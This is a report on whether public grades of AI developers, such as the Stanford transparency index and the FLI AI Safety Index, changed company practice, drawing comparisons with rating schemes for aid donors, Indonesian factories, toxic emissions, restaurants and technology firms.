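A better way to find out would be to ask the people who decide what to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kogen that examined Ranking Digital Rights, an index of how technology and telecommunications companies treat privacy and free expression. Kogen read the raters' internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence. The Stanford team has also talked at length with companies, but it has a stake in the answer, and companies may be polite to people who are about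 to grade them.

The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's website in July 2026. The next one will be harder to interpret, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores, and they matched some of their 2025 indicators to the EU's template. A company that fills in the template may therefore gain points on the Stanford index even if it ignores its grade.

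## Did safety report cards and openness ratings change company practice?

Unlike the Stanford index, the Future of Life Institute's index grades practice as well as disclosure. The institute has graded six companies in all four editions. It also recommends improvements to each company it grades, so outsiders can check which companies followed the advice.

### Four editions of the FLI index

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Alibaba Cloud in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and Mistral in the July 2026 edition. The highest possible score is 4.3.

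| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
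| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The average grade for the original six companies rose by about half a point in a year and then slipped. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved.

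The three highest scorers of 2024 gained 0.65 points on average, and the three lowest gained 0.11, though supporters of public grades would expect the lowest scorers to gain the most. Meta climbed from last place to fourth, but xAI and Z.ai finished below where they started.

Part of the early rise came from a change in the questions. In 2024, the domain that became "information sharing" covered lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and the company's Stanford score, among other things. By July 2025, the institute had moved lobbying to another domain and added questions on system prompts and documents describing how a model should behave. Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from D+ to A−, which accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.51 points the company gained overall. Google DeepMind's grade rose from D to B, and without that rise its overall score would have fallen.

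The reviewers changed too, and only four people have served on all four panels. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, though the company never published a safety framework. Swings of half a point may therefore reflect changes in the panel as much as changes in the company.

### Better documents, but not better plans

The grades for separate domains are more informative than the totals. This table compares the first edition with the latest:

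| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ → B− | D+ → D+ | B− → B− |
| OpenAI | D− → C+ | D− → D+ | D+ → C |
| Google DeepMind | D− → C | D → D | C+ → C |
| Meta | F → C− | F → F | D → D− |
| Z.ai | F → D− | F → F | D+ → C− |
| xAI | F → D | F → F | D → F |

All six companies improved on safety frameworks, where reviewers grade a published document. Only OpenAI improved on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Grades on current harms, the domain closest to how models behave in use, rose at two companies and fell at three.

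This is roughly what critics of paperwork would predict, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the institute has changed its criteria for current harms, most recently by adding safety incidents and military use. Second, a company may earn a low grade for existential safety because nobody yet knows how to control a system that poses such a risk, in which case pressure would not quickly produce a good plan.

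Companies seem to have gone backwards on at least one test of dangerous abilities, the human uplift trial. These trials measure how much an AI model helps people with a harmful task, such as planning a biological attack. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic as the only company to have run such trials on biological risk. A year later, the institute found that no company had run uplift trials on the flagship model it was grading.

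### Which advice did companies follow?

| Advice | Companies advised | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic has. Google DeepMind and Meta have shared details or published related policies. xAI has not |
| Strengthen a draft safety framework (July 2025) | xAI | xAI published a final version, but without the draft's capability thresholds |
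| Publish a safety framework (July 2025) | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither has |
| Answer the institute's survey (December 2025) | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta has |
| Publish a first plan for controlling superhuman AI (July 2025) | All seven companies then graded | Reviewers found no credible plan at any company |

The best evidence that the index had an effect comes from whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 the institute told four companies to publish theirs, as OpenAI had. By November, Anthropic had given the institute more details of its policy and promised to release a public version, which it did by the following summer. The institute recorded the promise in its progress notes, so the index at least gave Anthropic an occasion to make it.

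Besides the index, Anthropic faced pressure from a California law, passed in September 2025, that protects AI company employees who report serious risks. The law gives companies a reason to have a good policy, though less obviously a reason to publish it.

A scandal did more than ratings to make OpenAI publish the policy that the Future of Life Institute held up as the example. According to the institute, OpenAI published it only after journalists revealed that the company had made staff sign highly restrictive agreements not to criticize it.

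Publishing a policy doesn't ensure that managers follow it. In 2026, reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that did not live up to their policies. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how companies investigate complaints and check that the system works.

**Safety frameworks** predate the index, so it explains less of their adoption. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one to September 2023, more than a year before the first FLI grades. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, all six companies in the index's first edition promised governments they would publish one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by the time FLI graded them, and Meta and xAI did so later.

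METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Seven of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia) published theirs without ever appearing in the FLI index. The Seoul promise explains their frameworks at least as well as it explains Meta's and xAI's. The institute itself points to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe to explain the fuller versions published in 2026.

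xAI's case shows that a company can follow advice and still weaken its safety framework. In December 2025, the institute counted xAI's final framework as progress. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds and that the final version, released in August 2025, dropped them. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. xAI's grade for its framework was D+ both before and after the change.

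Meta improved more than any other company between the last two editions. It ran more safety tests, added detail to its framework and extended its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, to cover catastrophic risks. These changes all match advice it had received. However, reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, which may be the main reason for the improvement.

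### Who answers the survey

No law requires companies to answer the institute's questionnaire, so doing so is a fairly clear sign that a company cares about the index. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part.

A company that refused to take part had its grade lowered by one step in one of the six domains, which took only about 0.05 points off its overall score. OpenAI nevertheless took part in 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined by the end of that year. The institute called the five responses "a win for transparency" in its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

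The number of companies that answered stayed at five in 2026. Meta took part for the first time, but xAI, which had answered every previous survey, did not respond. Neither did DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. The share that answered fell from 63% to 56% because the institute now grades nine companies instead of eight.

The institute publishes the answers in full, which has put some information on the public record. Google DeepMind, for example, revealed details of its whistleblowing policy in its answers. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, cites this as an improvement.

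### What companies say about their grades

The clearest claims that the index works come from the people who run it. Tegmark told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the fact that more than half of the companies had answered it. He may well be right, since someone at each company has to collect the answers and get them approved. But he has an obvious interest in saying so, and the press coverage of the index quotes no company that credits it with a change.

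The companies that replied mostly objected to how raters had judged them. Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open-source developers. It argued that businesses can add their own safety controls to open-weight models, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

This is a fair objection to some of the grades, because the FLI index cannot count safeguards that a customer adds later. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, since Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and Meta has published a framework while releasing weights.

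Google DeepMind gave a similar response to a low rating from SaferAI in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) quotes the company as saying it is "committed to developing AI safely and securely". Google DeepMind added that the rating left out some of its safety work, which was true because SaferAI had looked only at the company's framework. Neither company promised to change anything.

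### Weaker pledges to pause

Several companies' safety frameworks once included a pledge to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for the available safeguards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this pledge. This is the most serious evidence against the FLI index, because these four companies have the highest grades and the index gives this pledge the most importance.

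Anthropic had previously promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Reviewers say that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid as well.

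The companies argue that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may build the same system a few months later, and the world is no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing if other leading developers do so at the same time, under terms that everyone can verify. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too.

A conditional promise to pause is much easier to get out of than an unconditional one. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide that the conditions had been met. If every company makes its promise depend on the others, they can all keep their promises without any of them pausing.

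The grades did little to discourage this retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet its grade for its framework rose:

| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

Reviewers credited Anthropic for detailed definitions, outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures, and a named officer responsible for the policy. These are real merits, and because the index has no fixed weights, they could outweigh the loss of the pause pledge. A company that looked only at its grade would conclude that it could drop its most demanding promise as long as it improved the rest of the document.

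Even a severe penalty might not have changed the outcome, because a letter grade is unlikely to outweigh the risk that a company loses its market position by pausing alone. Publishing a whistleblowing policy, by contrast, takes some staff time and causes a little embarrassment.

### How SaferAI rates the frameworks

SaferAI, which supplies the institute's criteria for safety frameworks, rated companies itself in October 2024 and July 2025. Meta's score rose from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in the first round but lower than Meta in the second.

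SaferAI changed what it counted between the two rounds, so this may not be a case of a company responding to a bad grade. In 2024 it considered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards, but in 2025 only safety frameworks. Meta had published its first framework between the rounds, and much of Google DeepMind's other work no longer counted.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them SaferAI staff, then scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

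| Part of the framework | Median company | Copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Supporters of grades expect companies to copy one another's good practices once a rater points them out. Companies still have much to copy, especially in governance. Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, has a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic has an executive role close to a risk officer's. No company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

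Writing such commitments down is easy, so the obstacle is probably what they would require. Giving a risk officer the power to block a launch, for example, becomes expensive when the officer uses it. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the passages on such requirements, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. They also found commitments that had become vaguer between versions without explanation.

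The raters acknowledge that their scores are strict. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, told Semafor that at first companies "weren't even writing down their plans". Compared with that, a vague framework is progress, because outsiders can see when a company weakens it.

G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. SaferAI clearly influenced the company's published commitments, but through advice it gave before the grading rather than through the grade itself, and it then had to grade a document it had worked on.

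### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what companies do without a regular public grade. It examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government, 15 of them in 2023. Nobody had set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

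Companies did best where disclosure was easy or useful to them. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments, and only those two had formal arrangements to share safety information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%.

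The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also lead the 2026 FLI index. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign did better because their practices already fitted the commitments. The top three companies in the FLI index have been the same since the first edition, so their high grades may also reflect what they were already like more than anything the institute did.

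The study also shows how much a score depends on the standard used. OpenAI's 83% and its D+ from the Future of Life Institute are based on evidence collected only about a month apart. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The institute's panel judged whether a company's efforts were adequate to the danger, and found almost all of them inadequate.

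Because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, their study can't show whether grading made any company keep its promises. Later events suggest that neither promises nor grades are reliable. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, only a few months after receiving its first FLI grade, and the political reaction described in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) centered on Google's promises at Seoul, not its grade. xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card, although its own framework said it would share test results.

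### Openness ratings

Raters of openness have found plenty of open-washing but have little evidence that they have reduced it. In a 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 46 text and image generators. They found that developers used the term "open source" freely, but many of the models were at best open-weight. Developers were particularly reluctant to describe their training data.

Some companies still call their models open source while withholding the training data. In December 2025, Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 3 models under a permissive license and spoke of open-sourcing them, but kept the training data private. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton, has drawn similar complaints.

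There is no clear case of a developer releasing its data or code, changing a license or dropping the term "open source" because of an openness rating. The models at the top of these tables were open before anyone rated them. BigScience had published BloomZ before Dingemanse and Liesenfeld put their first table online. Artificial Analysis used OLMo 3 as an example when writing its rules, so the model's high score is not a response to them.

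The lack of a clear case in which ratings changed a company's practice is weak evidence that they have no effect, because they usually grade a model once and developers rarely release more of an old model later. A better test would compare each developer's successive models before and after the ratings began. The Stanford index allows this comparison for Mistral, which became less open when it stopped releasing its flagship model's weights.

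Developers also have a good reason to keep calling their models "open source." The label attracts programmers and customers, most of whom need only the weights and a suitable license, and the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements. A developer that accepted a rater's stricter definition would give up these benefits just to describe its model more accurately.

Raters of openness and raters of safety sometimes want opposite things. A developer that releases a model's weights scores higher with Artificial Analysis and the European index. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's first index criticized Meta for releasing weights, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing them. Meta cannot satisfy both kinds of rater, but it can cite a grade in support of either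 choice.

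## Did grades change behaviour in other fields, and through whom?

Some rating schemes in other fields have run long enough for researchers to compare organizations before and after grading, and occasionally with similar ungraded organizations. The results also give some idea of who made the grades matter, which helps in judging whether grades could influence AI developers in the same way.

The closest parallel to the AI indices is the Aid Transparency Index, in which Publish What You Fund, a small British campaign group, ranks aid agencies and development banks by how much they publish about the money they give. The 2020 edition covered 47 donors and 35 indicators. Like the Stanford team, the group has no formal power over the organizations it grades and spends a lot of time corresponding with them. Weaver (2020) describes "a heavy dose of donor cat herding" in *The promise*, a post on the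 group's own website.

In *A Race to the Top*, Honig and Weaver (2019) compared what donors published before and after the Aid Transparency Index began to cover them, and interviewed more than 150 people who knew the field. They concluded that the index made donors more open, mainly by influencing the officials in charge. Those officials learned from the criteria what good disclosure looked like, and they did not want to rank below their counterparts at other agencies. Staff who already favored openness could also cite a poor ranking when arguing with their superiors. Taxpayers and the people who receive aid seem to have mattered much less.

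Honig and Weaver found that aid agencies responded very differently from one another to being ranked. The donors had promised at a 2011 summit in Busan, South Korea, to publish their data in a common format, so they were ranked on something they had already agreed to do. AI developers have made no comparable promise about training data or computing. Aid agencies also have less to lose by publishing than AI developers do, because no rival will use an agency's list of projects to take its customers.

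The index is evidence that a grade can increase disclosure. Weaver treats better aid as a hoped-for result of that disclosure, which the index has not yet produced.

### Factories in Indonesia

A rating scheme for Indonesian factories provides better evidence that grades can change practice. In the early 1990s the country's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, had legal limits on water pollution but little ability to enforce them. It had never imposed a fine, and the authorities lost 90% of their environmental and health cases in court. In 1995 it began publishing ratings instead, under a program called PROPER, which gave each factory one of five colors:

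- **Black:** the factory had made almost no effort to control pollution.
- **Red:** it had made some effort but exceeded the legal limits.
- **Blue:** it met the limits and reported its pollution reasonably often.
- **Green:** its pollution was at most half the limit, and it maintained its equipment well.
- **Gold:** its pollution was below 5% of the limit, and it met international standards of excellence.

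BAPEDAL chose 187 large polluters, which could not refuse to take part. In June 1995 it told them their colors privately and warned them that it would publish new ratings in December. García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, give the results for the 168 factories that BAPEDAL rated in all four rounds:

| Round | Black | Red | Blue | Green | Share meeting legal limits |
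|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1995 (private) | 6 | 103 | 55 | 4 | 35% |
| December 1995 | 3 | 95 | 67 | 3 | 42% |
| July 1997 | 3 | 77 | 81 | 7 | 52% |
| June 1998 | 1 | 91 | 70 | 6 | 45% |

Five of the six Black factories and 27 of the 103 Red ones had already improved by December 1995, before the public had seen any ratings. Similarly, the average score in the 2025 Stanford index rose by nearly ten points while companies were replying to their drafts. The later decline coincided with the Asian financial crisis, when many factories had more urgent problems than their ratings.

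The factories might have become cleaner without PROPER, so García López and colleagues compared them with others that BAPEDAL monitored but had not rated. They used monthly readings from June 1993 to June 1997. Their main measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down waste in the water. They had readings for 132 factories, 76 of them in the program.

Their model estimates the change in the logarithm of the pollution concentration after a factory joined, allowing for fixed differences between factories and for separate trends in each industry. For factories with poor records, it gives a change of −0.178 after one month and a further −0.212 after six months. Together these imply that pollution fell to

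*e*^(−0.178 − 0.212) = *e*^(−0.390) ≈ 0.68

of its previous level, a reduction of about 32%. A second measure of water pollution gave 33%. Factories with good records showed no immediate response, and their later improvement disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

The worst performers in Indonesia's PROPER programme improved most, as supporters of public grades would expect. Embarrassment may be one reason. The official who conceived PROPER thought bad publicity would be especially powerful in a culture where losing face is shameful. But a factory that has done nothing about pollution can also make cheap improvements that a cleaner one has already made. In the FLI index, by contrast, the three lowest scorers of 2024 gained the least. A low-scoring AI developer can easily publish a missing policy, but it has no such easy way to improve its plan for controlling superhuman AI.

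The study has weaknesses. BAPEDAL did not choose the rated factories at random, although García López and colleagues found no systematic difference between them and the comparison group. Factories reported about a third of the readings themselves, and these tended to be lower than the agency's own, but allowing for this barely changes the main result. Factories could also have lowered the concentration of their waste by adding water, but their water use rose by no more than about 10%. At 44 factories with poor records and enough data, the amount of waste, measured by oxygen demand, fell by an estimated 6.2 tons a day.

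### Who put pressure on the factories

In a later study of 145 factories, *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*, the same three researchers (García, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) found that foreign-owned factories were more likely to improve than private Indonesian ones. Factories in densely populated areas, particularly on Java, also responded more. A factory's initial rating mattered more than its ownership or location. The ownership and location results suggest outside pressure, since a foreign owner may have a reputation to protect in other countries, and a factory in a crowded area has more neighbors who can complain.

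Managers explained PROPER's effect somewhat differently. García and colleagues cite a 1998 survey that asked managers to rank the ways PROPER might have worked. The answers they most often ranked first or second included greater awareness of environmental problems and, after bad ratings, more pressure from local communities and the news media. Pressure from shareholders also seemed to matter. BAPEDAL had sent each factory a one-page checklist of its performance, and managers said this showed them shortcomings they had not known about.

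PROPER therefore served partly as a free inspection. An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than any rater does, so it is unlikely to learn of a technical fault from a grade. A grade could still show the company that it has no policy on something, as Stanford CRFM hoped its checklist would.

Outsiders can apply pressure without caring about the environment themselves. García López and colleagues point out that bankers and neighbors may react because they "fear that others fear it" and expect lower sales, lawsuits or falling property values. A small group who do care can therefore have a large effect if others expect them to act.

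PROPER collapsed in 1998 and returned in 2002 with broader criteria. Its reputation has suffered since. In 2014 Greenpeace Indonesia called it a greenwashing exercise with unclear criteria (Jong 2014, Jakarta Post). Petromindo's *PROPER Awards* reports that the program assessed 4,495 companies for 2024 and rated 1,313 of them Red and 16 Black, so about three in ten still fell short. The early study shows that publicity can produce a large improvement at badly run factories within a few months, but not that the effect lasts for decades.

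Banks apparently still use the ratings less than the government would like. When the program was 30 years old, Indonesia's state news agency quoted an environment official who hoped that lenders and investors would use the ratings to judge companies' risks (ANTARA, 2025).

### Investors and toxic chemicals

In the United States, researchers have paid more attention to investors. A 1986 law required companies to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released but, as *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* notes, did not require them to release less. The resulting public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, gives no grades, but anyone can use its figures to rank companies.

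The government first published the figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that the average company in the inventory lost $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

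This seems to show that investors punished polluters and that polluters responded, but share prices can fall for several reasons. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), Cohen, who co-wrote the share-price study, reviews research on oil spills, chemical spills and prosecutions. Several studies found that the fall in a company's value after such events was no larger than the fines and clean-up costs investors expected. If so, the fall reflected those costs, with no extra loss for a damaged reputation.

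*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, casts even more doubt on the effect of disclosure. It found that refineries had become much cleaner since reporting began, but mostly as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic emissions were also lower in states with stricter rules on toxic chemicals.

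The same study re-examined the effect on share prices. Every company's figures come out on the same day, so any other news that affects the oil industry that day will move many of the shares together. An analysis that treats each company as separate evidence will therefore overstate the certainty of its result. Once the study corrected for this, the fall in oil companies' share prices was no longer statistically significant. The study suggests that state and local governments, which could use the figures to put pressure on companies, were the most likely audience for the inventory.

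These results come from refineries, an unusually regulated industry, so they don't rule out an effect on investors in other industries. But they do make the inventory weak evidence that publicity alone changes behaviour. Cohen also cites evidence that emissions fell more in states where environmental groups had more members. Such groups and local residents can use the figures to oppose a factory's permit application. Many corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched competitors' figures closely to see who was leading and who was behind, much as aid officials watched one another's rankings.

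Cohen warns against assuming that other disclosure programs will work because the inventory did, unless we know how it worked. The warning applies to anyone who cites the inventory in support of AI grades. If the inventory worked through local governments, an AI index needs readers with similar powers.

### Diners and their restaurants

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the standard example of a label that reaches ordinary customers. In 1998, the county introduced cards showing a restaurant's latest hygiene inspection result, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

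Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the last of these results in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more complete records, and found that it was not supported. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement as Los Angeles.

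Their work doesn't rule out that diners used the cards and that restaurants cleaned up for inspections, but the example no longer shows that the grades prevented illness. Inspectors may also have scored more generously when a few points decided whether a restaurant got an A. This is a reason not to treat an AI developer's higher grade as evidence of fewer accidents, even when customers clearly care about the grade.

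### Stars for technology companies

Two schemes have graded technology companies on matters closer to AI transparency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, began publishing *Who Has Your Back?* in 2011. It gave companies stars for practices such as telling users when the government asked for their data and publishing figures on those requests. Apple earned one star out of six in 2013 and all six in 2014.

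Between those two editions, Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and technology companies had to convince customers around the world that they were not helping the agency. The scandal gave Apple a strong reason to change, and the stars gave it a list of changes to make and a visible way to show that it had made them. Similarly, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after press reports about its restrictive agreements with staff.

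The big American telephone companies faced the same scandal and appeared on the same list, but AT&T and Verizon had only one star out of five in 2017. They had fewer foreign customers to reassure, and people often have little choice of network. The contrast suggests that a grade changes behaviour more when customers are already worried and can leave.

The other scheme is Ranking Digital Rights, the index that Kogen found had influenced companies. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network of investors concerned with companies' social impact, has also used it when asking technology companies to improve. These requests aren't binding, and the founders of Google and Meta hold enough votes to defeat a shareholder resolution. Investors who dislike a company's grade cannot easily change its policy, though they can sell their shares.

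### Fellow professionals in AI

Wan and colleagues hope policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors will act on their index. Experience with aid suggests that staff at AI companies and their counterparts at rival firms may act on it too.

This group looks most like the officials who responded to the Aid Transparency Index. People who grade AI developers often know the developers' employees, and people sometimes move between the two roles. For example, Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 Stanford index, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that another member of the team independently reviewed his contributions. Such moves create possible conflicts of interest, but they also put people who know the criteria inside the companies.

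Peer pressure, though, pulls people toward whatever their peers consider normal. Aid officials' governments had agreed that openness should be the norm. At large AI developers, keeping quiet about data and computing has become normal, so an executive who does so will not feel embarrassed in front of peers at other firms. Peer pressure could work better for safety tests or whistleblowing policies, where several leading companies already publish something.

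Staff also have mixed interests. Many own shares in their employer, so unlike an aid official who publishes a list of projects, they may lose money if disclosure leads to a lawsuit or a delayed launch.

### Do business customers make developers more open?

Business customers are a plausible audience because developers that sell mainly to them score much higher on the Stanford index. The 2025 edition has only four such companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon), so it is worth checking how much the gap depends on which companies we compare:

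| Companies compared | Average, mainly business customers | Average, other developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 68 (4 companies) | 29 (9 companies) | 39 |
| Those that wrote their own reports | 68 (4) | 36 (3) | 32 |
| The same, without IBM | 59 (3) | 36 (3) | 23 |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 39 (Amazon only) | 38 (4) | 1 |

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which explains a little of the gap. Leaving out IBM, which had an exceptional score, narrows it further. The gap almost disappears among the large developers in the last row, but Amazon is the only one of them that sells mainly to businesses.

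The pattern could therefore reflect the kind of model each company builds as much as who buys it. IBM, Writer and AI21 train cheaper models than the leading developers and have less to hide from competitors. Amazon was already selling models to businesses through its cloud service in 2023, but it came last in the index that year, so its customers had not made it open by then. Its score rose only after the Stanford team asked it to write a report.

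Even if business customers demand openness, they may not need a public grade to get it. A bank that wants to know how a developer tested its model can ask during contract negotiations and sign a confidentiality agreement, which keeps the answer from the public. Small businesses can't bargain like this, so a grade would be more useful to them, but each one has little influence on a developer.

A government department or large company could change this by writing a grade into its purchasing rules. There seems to be no documented case of a major buyer requiring a minimum score on the Stanford or FLI index. A buyer concerned about safety would do better to require particular disclosures, such as risk-test results, than a total score. A minimum total of 50 would admit Writer and exclude Anthropic and OpenAI, which both disclose more about risks and safeguards.

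### Investors and insurers

Google, Meta, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba are all publicly traded, so a researcher could repeat Hamilton's test by checking how their share prices move on the day a new grade comes out. But these companies have large businesses besides AI models, and many other things affect their share prices, so a grade's effect would be hard to detect.

Investors may react only slightly to AI grades. The Toxics Release Inventory gave investors figures they had not seen before, but the FLI index is based mostly on documents that are already public, so a well-informed investor should learn little from the letter grade. Stanford's reports sometimes contain new facts, but many concern things like staffing and data work, which investors may not connect with profits.

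Cohen found that financial analysts had little use for environmental disclosures, partly because the format did not help them judge a company's performance. AI grades have the same problem. An analyst can include an expected fine in a profit forecast, but would struggle to use a D+ for existential safety. The indicators most likely to interest analysts are those that reveal future costs, which developers are most reluctant to disclose. For example, the sources of training data could indicate the risk of copyright lawsuits.

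Insurers have a similar interest, because they would have to pay if a model caused damage they had insured. They can also ask for information privately and charge more if a company refuses. As with purchasing rules, there seems to be no documented case of an insurer setting a price or refusing cover because of an AI transparency grade. An insurer would first need evidence that low-scoring developers cause more losses, and nobody has shown this.

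### The missing neighbors

There are many ordinary users, but they are badly placed to act on grades because they rarely see one when they open a chatbot and often can't choose the model. The history of *Who Has Your Back?* suggests that a scandal could make them pay attention for a while, and a developer might then use an existing checklist to show that it had improved.

AI has no close equivalent of the people living near a polluting factory, who knew which factory to blame, suffered from its pollution, and could complain to local officials who had some power over it. The closest are people who live near data centers. They have good reason to care about Stanford's indicators on energy and water, and in many places they can object when a company wants to build. But a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon could harm people anywhere, and a developer does not usually need permission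 from their local officials to release it.

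## How rated organisations raise grades without improving

An organisation can often get a better grade more easily by gaming the rating than by doing better work. Gaming means raising a grade without improving what the rater wants to measure. Researchers in other fields have measured four forms of it: an organisation can stop improving once it reaches a better tier, influence what the rater measures, report too favourably on itself, or put pressure on the rater. There is less evidence about gaming by AI developers, partly because outsiders can't check many of the answers developers give to raters.

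### Stopping at the line

American fuel-economy labels show whole numbers, so 28.4 miles per gallon becomes 28 and 28.5 becomes 29. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers manipulated their ratings to just qualify for the better label. They did the same to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax, a US tax on inefficient cars that rises in steps. The last tenth of a mile per gallon needed to reach a threshold changes the label or the tax bill but saves a driver almost nothing.

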